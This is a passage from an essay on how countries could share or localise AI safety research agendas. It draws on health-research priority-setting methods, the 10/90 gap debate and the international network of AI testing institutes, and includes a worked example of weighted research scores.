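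Newspapers report little about the three groups in this section. In a sample of 1,060 summaries of negative effects, the human coders labelled 140 as mainly about economic harm, 20 about mental and emotional harm, seven about sexual content and two about harm to children. A funder who treated these counts as public priorities and spent in proportion to them would spend 70 times as much on economic harm as on harm to children. Journalists may cover child abuse less often because victims need privacy or because editors prefer other stories, and neither reason makes the research less important.

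Experts in the Delphi study rated users and other affected people as the most vulnerable of the seven groups they considered, but this rating doesn't show what those people would choose. Asking them for their general opinions may not show it either. In PRISM, the qualities that people called important beforehand were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring one chatbot reply to another.

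A more useful survey would ask people who have experienced the harm to choose between projects of equal cost. Women in Lagos and Lyon might all say they are very worried about sexual deepfakes, but choose differently between software that detects the images, a service that removes them within an hour, and research on how to make the police respond. The women in Lagos might choose the police research because officers there ignore complaints, while the women in Lyon might choose the removal service because their complaints already get a response. Interviewers should ask for these reasons, because a removal service built in France could still help women in Nigeria, but a study of the French police probably wouldn't.

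## How could a shared agenda allow for local differences?

A shared research agenda needs room for work that many countries can use, such as a service that removes deepfakes, and for work that helps only one country, such as a study of its police. Health researchers have argued about how to include both since the 1990s, and their experience suggests that writing a fair list of priorities is easier than getting funders to follow it. In AI, ten members of an international network share methods for testing models, but most plans for new institutes and shared computing are still proposals.

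### The case for and against one agenda

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, make the models that people use around the world. A flaw in one of these models can affect users in a hundred countries, and a fix can reach those users too.

Some harms also cross borders. In Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), a panel discussion, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that criminal networks running scam centres in places such as Myanmar and Cambodia cost Americans alone billions of dollars a year. He said AI could help them clone voices and automate their messages. Research on how South-East Asian scammers work would therefore protect Americans too.

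Sharing also saves money. Suppose a test of hacking ability costs $1 million to build and $20,000 to run. Ten institutes would spend $10.2 million in total if each built and ran its own test, but only $1.2 million if they built one together and each ran it. However, a mistake in the shared test would mislead all ten.

In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, Podar, Baffour and colleagues compare weak regulation in one country to a hole in a bucket. Their example is the Chinese infant formula contaminated with melamine in 2008, which harmed more than 300,000 children and led 24 countries to impose bans. They also point to aviation, where common safety standards benefit every country. These are good arguments for common rules, but countries can follow the same rules without sharing research priorities. Norway and Kenya can apply the same aviation standards while Norwegian engineers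 study ice on wings and Kenyan engineers study bird strikes.

The main argument against a single agenda is that whoever writes it also decides what it leaves out. *Setting Research Priorities To Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Diarrhoea by 2015* was meant to guide major global donors, and it says that its global focus isn't intended to downplay local and regional issues. That is a reasonable limit for a study, but a donor who funds only the priorities it lists will still miss those issues.

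A shared agenda's title can lead contributors to leave out relevant problems. Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation told the Brookings panel that "AI safety" has no clear definition in Latin America and no perfect translation in Spanish. Discussion there centres on bias, fairness, transparency, privacy and human oversight. If asked to add to a list of "AI safety" problems, some Latin American experts might omit their main concerns, thinking they belonged to another field. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies suggested a broad global definition that each region could adapt.

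### Four ways to share an agenda

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who pays | What it can fail to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list with one order | An international panel | Mainly large funders that adopt the list | Problems that are serious in only a few countries |
| One list with regional weights | Experts score the research, and each region weights the criteria | Regional funders, or a shared fund divided by region | Problems that nobody put on the list |
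| A common core with locally run research | An international body chooses the core, and regions choose the rest | A shared fund for the core, and local budgets or grants for the rest | Local problems in countries with no research budget |
| Separate agendas with shared data and methods | Each country or region | Each country or region | Expensive problems that every country leaves to the others |

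A single ranking of research priorities works well for one funder with a clear purpose, such as preventing as many deaths as possible worldwide, but less well for twenty governments with different purposes.

Regional weights allow people with different values to use the same expert scores, but the weights can only reorder what is already on the list. If nobody has proposed research on police who ignore complaints about deepfakes, no set of weights will add it. Malawi, Nigeria and Zimbabwe avoided this problem when setting priorities for research on how to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their children. Yoshida and colleagues describe how 40 to 70 people in each country, including frontline health workers and people living with HIV, proposed and scored the research ideas. The organisers didn't add separate weights, because the people whose values the weights would have represented had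 already done the scoring.

If countries shared a core research agenda, they would mostly argue about what belongs in it. The "areas of mutual interest" in the Singapore Consensus are obvious candidates, since developers lose little by sharing that work. But a poor country might have excellent tests for biological misuse and no money to study anything else. A shared fund would need to pay for some local research without choosing the topics.

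Separate agendas are the easiest to agree on because no government gives anything up, but they are poor at funding research that mostly helps people elsewhere. Viergever (2013), in *The mismatch between the health research and development (R&D) that is needed*, points out that national health funders often have a legal duty to serve their own country and answer to its parliament. It is doubtful that they can be expected to fund research that matters only abroad. An AI safety institute with a national security mission is in much the same position.

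### What the "10/90 gap" did and didn't show

Health research funding has been badly matched to need in the past. According to Viergever, an international commission showed in 1990 that less than 10% of global health research spending went to the health problems of developing countries, where more than 90% of preventable deaths occurred. This became known as the "10/90 gap".

The claim changed as people repeated it. *Poverty-related and neglected diseases* gives the 1990 figures as less than 5% of spending, for diseases *specific to* developing countries, and 93% of preventable deaths. *Creating a locally driven research agenda for the ethnic minorities* describes the gap as 10% of funding for diseases that affect 90% of the world's population. Heart disease kills people in developing countries but isn't specific to them, so research on it could count towards the 10% but not the 5%.

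Stevens (2004), in *Diseases of poverty and the 10/90 Gap*, rejects the figure. He argues that rich and poor countries increasingly suffer from the same diseases, and that tropical diseases caused only 0.5% of deaths even in poor countries with high mortality. He says treatments already exist for most of what kills poor people, so the real problem is access. Stevens wrote for the International Policy Network, and his paper also defends drug patents, but his point about access is strong. Research is still needed, though, to work out how to get cheap treatments to the people who need them.

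Later measurements support a weaker version of the original claim. *Poverty-related and neglected diseases* finds that 26 such diseases cause 14% of the world's disease burden and receive 1.3% of health research spending. *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025) compares each disease's share of 8.6 million articles with its share of the healthy years that people lose to illness, disability and early death. The mismatch fell by about half between 1999 and 2019.

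Schmallenbach and colleagues found that the mismatch between research and disease burden fell because infectious diseases declined in the places where they did most damage. The fall doesn't reflect progress by funders, because researchers hardly changed what they studied. When the study kept each disease's share of research at its 1999 level and let only the disease burden change, the mismatch fell just as much. When it held the burden fixed and let only the research change, the mismatch didn't fall at all. Research can shift quickly, however. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis rose from 3% of disease-specific articles in 2019 to 12–14% in 2020–2021, when COVID-19 also threatened the countries that do most of the research.

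Even if research funding matched disease burden exactly, it might not be fair. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, notes that back and neck pain caused 3.37% of the global burden in 2019, while malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%. Proportional funding would give each pair almost the same amount, although back pain doesn't directly kill anyone. It would also ignore how much each project costs and what it is likely to achieve. Wang adds that disease statistics emphasise immediate causes, so funders who follow them may neglect social causes such as poor living conditions. Still, Wang doesn't think current spending is better, and sees the principle as a possible starting point if the statistics include social causes.

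An AI version of the 10/90 gap would be harder to calculate. Researchers have no count of AI harms comparable to the statistics on disease, and the countries with the fewest researchers probably record the fewest harms. Funding in proportion to past harm would also ignore catastrophes that haven't happened, so tests for biological misuse would get nothing. Funders need expert judgement about future harms as well as records of past ones.

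### How the health method works, step by step

The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method combines expert judgement with local values. Tomlinson, Chopra and colleagues (2007), in *Setting Priorities in Child Health Research Investments for South Africa*, describe the first use of the method for a single country:

1. Six South African specialists defined the task. They wanted to reduce deaths among South African children under five over the next ten years.
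2. They identified the seven leading causes of death. For each cause, experts proposed three ideas for improving the delivery of existing care, three for making existing treatments cheaper or easier to deliver, and three for inventing new treatments. That made 7 × 3 × 3 = 63 ideas.
3. Each specialist independently scored every idea on five criteria, with three questions per criterion. The criteria were whether research could answer the question ethically, whether the resulting treatment would work, whether the country could deliver and afford it, how many deaths it could prevent, and whether it would make health more equal.
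4. Another 30 people, including academics, officials and members of the public, ranked the criteria. The organisers turned these ranks into weights.
5. The weighted average of an idea's five scores gave its final score out of 100.

In the full method, funders then compare these scores with each project's cost and choose the best mix they can afford.

Nine of the ten highest-ranked ideas were about delivering existing care, such as vitamin A supplements, hand washing and antibiotics for pneumonia. Developing an HIV vaccine ranked 37th before weighting and 39th after, although HIV caused about 40% of deaths among young children. The specialists doubted that researchers could succeed soon, and thought a vaccine would do little for equity when it first came out.

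Allowing the same number of ideas for each cause of death kept a popular disease from filling the list. An AI exercise could do the same for regions, for example by reserving ten places each for problems that African, Asian and Latin American researchers propose. This wouldn't guarantee those problems a high rank, but it would ensure that they were scored.

Organisers have often skipped the step that brings in local values. Yoshida and colleagues found that 38 of the first 50 exercises didn't involve a wider group. Five of the other 12 were global studies of child deaths that used the same weights, which came from members of an international network. The remaining seven ran their own consultations, most of them with 70 people or fewer. The 30 people consulted in South Africa were a convenience sample that included academics from three universities in Cape Town, so they may not have shared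 the values of parents in a rural village. Yoshida and colleagues suggest consulting 500 to 1,000 carefully chosen people for a national exercise.

### The same scores under two sets of weights

The next example uses invented scores for AI research but real weights from health research. The international network weighted reducing disease at 1.75 and each of the other criteria between 0.86 and 0.96, so the example uses 0.91 for those. The South African group's weights were 1.30 for equity, 1.09 for effectiveness, 1.02 for deliverability, 0.91 for reducing deaths and 0.81 for answerability. In the example, "harm averted" replaces the network's criterion of reducing disease and the South African group's criterion of reducing deaths.

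| Research direction | Answerable | Effective | Deliverable | Harm averted | Equity | Network's weights | South African weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for biological misuse | 80 | 60 | 60 | 95 | 50 | 73.1 (1st) | 66.8 (3rd) |
| Safety in local languages | 85 | 70 | 70 | 55 | 90 | 71.0 (2nd) | 74.8 (1st) |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 80 | 70 | 65 | 80 | 45 | 69.9 (3rd) | 66.0 (4th) |
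| Detection of deepfake fraud | 75 | 65 | 65 | 60 | 75 | 66.8 (4th) | 68.2 (2nd) |

The South African score for local languages, for example, is

(0.81 × 85 + 1.09 × 70 + 1.02 × 70 + 0.91 × 55 + 1.30 × 90) ÷ 5.13 = 74.8,

where 5.13 is the sum of the weights.

All four directions change rank, although the experts' scores are the same. A funder who could afford two projects would choose biological tests and local languages under the network's weights, but local languages and fraud detection under the South African ones. Work on local languages gets funded either way, so the two groups could pay for it together without settling their disagreement about the rest.

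Weighting may have left the top 20 ideas unchanged in the real South African exercise partly because the organisers compared their weighted list with an equal-weight list. When two groups lean in opposite directions, their rankings can differ more from each other than either does from an equal-weight ranking. In the invented example, equal weights would put local languages first (74) and biological tests second (69), with the other two ideas tied on 68. Switching to the South African weights changes the order only by moving fraud detection from joint third to second, ahead of biological tests.

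Participants in global and national exercises have ranked the criteria differently. In a global exercise on mental health described by Yoshida and colleagues, 43 people ranked effectiveness first and equity fourth out of five, whereas the South African group ranked equity first. The two exercises covered different health problems and consulted few people, so this is only modest evidence that national values differ from global ones.

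There is less sign of disagreement about the research itself. Tomlinson and colleagues say their results were in line with a Delphi study of international experts. The sharper contrast was between the South African list and what large funders paid for. They cite a finding that 97% of grants from two of the largest non-profit funders, the US National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation, were for developing new technologies. New technologies could reduce child deaths by about 22%, a third of the reduction that full use of existing ones could achieve. Better weights wouldn't have fixed this, because the money went elsewhere even though experts in South Africa and abroad already broadly agreed.

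### What governments already share on AI

The main international body for government AI testing began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports that the new name reflects a renewed focus on methods for testing and evaluation. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom coordinates their work in 2026. Kenya is the only African member, and the network doesn't include China, India or any Latin American country.

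Besides the joint tests in several languages, the members have agreed on some principles. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists eight. Most are about good method, such as setting a clear objective, checking the quality of results and reporting enough detail for others to repeat the test. One says that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures. The paper lists what evaluators should prioritise as an open question.

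The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time it completed its first guidance on best practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes papers by individual members, including one in which France's institute suggests that evaluators with limited resources first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. They can then start with quick tests and run more thorough ones only if they find something. This advice would lead to different research in different places, because a French regulator may need to decide whether a company has met its legal duties, while a Kenyan ministry may need to decide which chatbot to buy.

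Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about how they test models, but would withhold details that could help attackers, such as test data on biological weapons or hacking. That seems sensible, but it limits how much shared methods can help countries outside the network. Paraguay, for example, could copy a published test of medical advice, but would have to trust other governments' results on biological misuse.

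So far, the network most resembles separate agendas with shared methods. It has no common ranking of research. NIST said in February 2026 that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Members can advocate for their own interests and still write a good testing manual together, but agreeing on a ranking meant to serve everyone would be much harder.

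### Which proposals have money behind them?

National governments fund their own institutes, and Microsoft has promised to support the Global South network. Beyond these, most ideas for helping other regions do their own research are proposals.

One is the African institute that Segun and colleagues want. Podar and colleagues, who represent youth groups in Africa, Asia and the United States, want richer countries to help set up institutes across the Global South. In a report for the February 2025 Paris summit, they proposed a feasibility study within six months and initial groundwork within two years. Existing institutes would offer fellowships, run joint evaluations and work with local partners on "localised adaptation blueprints" for adjusting safety methods to a country's languages, laws and infrastructure.

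These blueprints would suit a common core with local research, but they start from methods that richer countries have already chosen. A blueprint could explain how to run a British test for cybercrime in Bangladesh without addressing whether Bangladesh needs a different test. The fellowships might do more for local priorities if researchers can choose their own topics and have jobs to return to.

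Kraprayoon proposed that AI companies and Western countries provide specialised AI tools, credits for computing power, and "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. He also suggested schemes for sharing skilled staff. Such support could help South-East Asian governments defend against scams, since they may know the criminals' methods but be unable to afford the tools.

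Researchers who rely on others for access to a model can also lose it. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program told the Brookings panel that leading AI companies usually decide alone which parts of a model to release and, in some cases, who may use them. She warned that governments could also restrict access in the name of national security. If an African institute spent two years building tests around a model and then lost access to it, much of the work might be wasted. A contract that guaranteed access for the length of a project would help, as would funding that researchers could spend with any provider.

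*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a larger proposal from September 2026, in which the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. Such a body could pay for the tests that every country needs, but a mandate to oversee advanced models might not cover research on local languages or fraud.

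Health research illustrates the risk of creating a body without a budget. The Global Forum for Health Research tracked what the world spent on health research, but according to Viergever it never fully surveyed what new knowledge people needed, and it later closed. He recommends an observatory that would track spending, survey needs and bring funders together. Ideally, it would be linked to a pooled fund that could pay for the priorities it identified.

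A region can find out what it needs without waiting for a global body. For *Research priorities in maternal and neonatal health in Africa*, a programme of the African Academy of Sciences used the CHNRI method with more than 900 experts from across the continent, who proposed and scored research options while outside stakeholders weighted the criteria. An African exercise on AI safety could use the same method and would cost far less than an institute or a data centre. Experts would have more reason to take part if funders agreed beforehand to pay for the three highest-scoring options, whatever they were.
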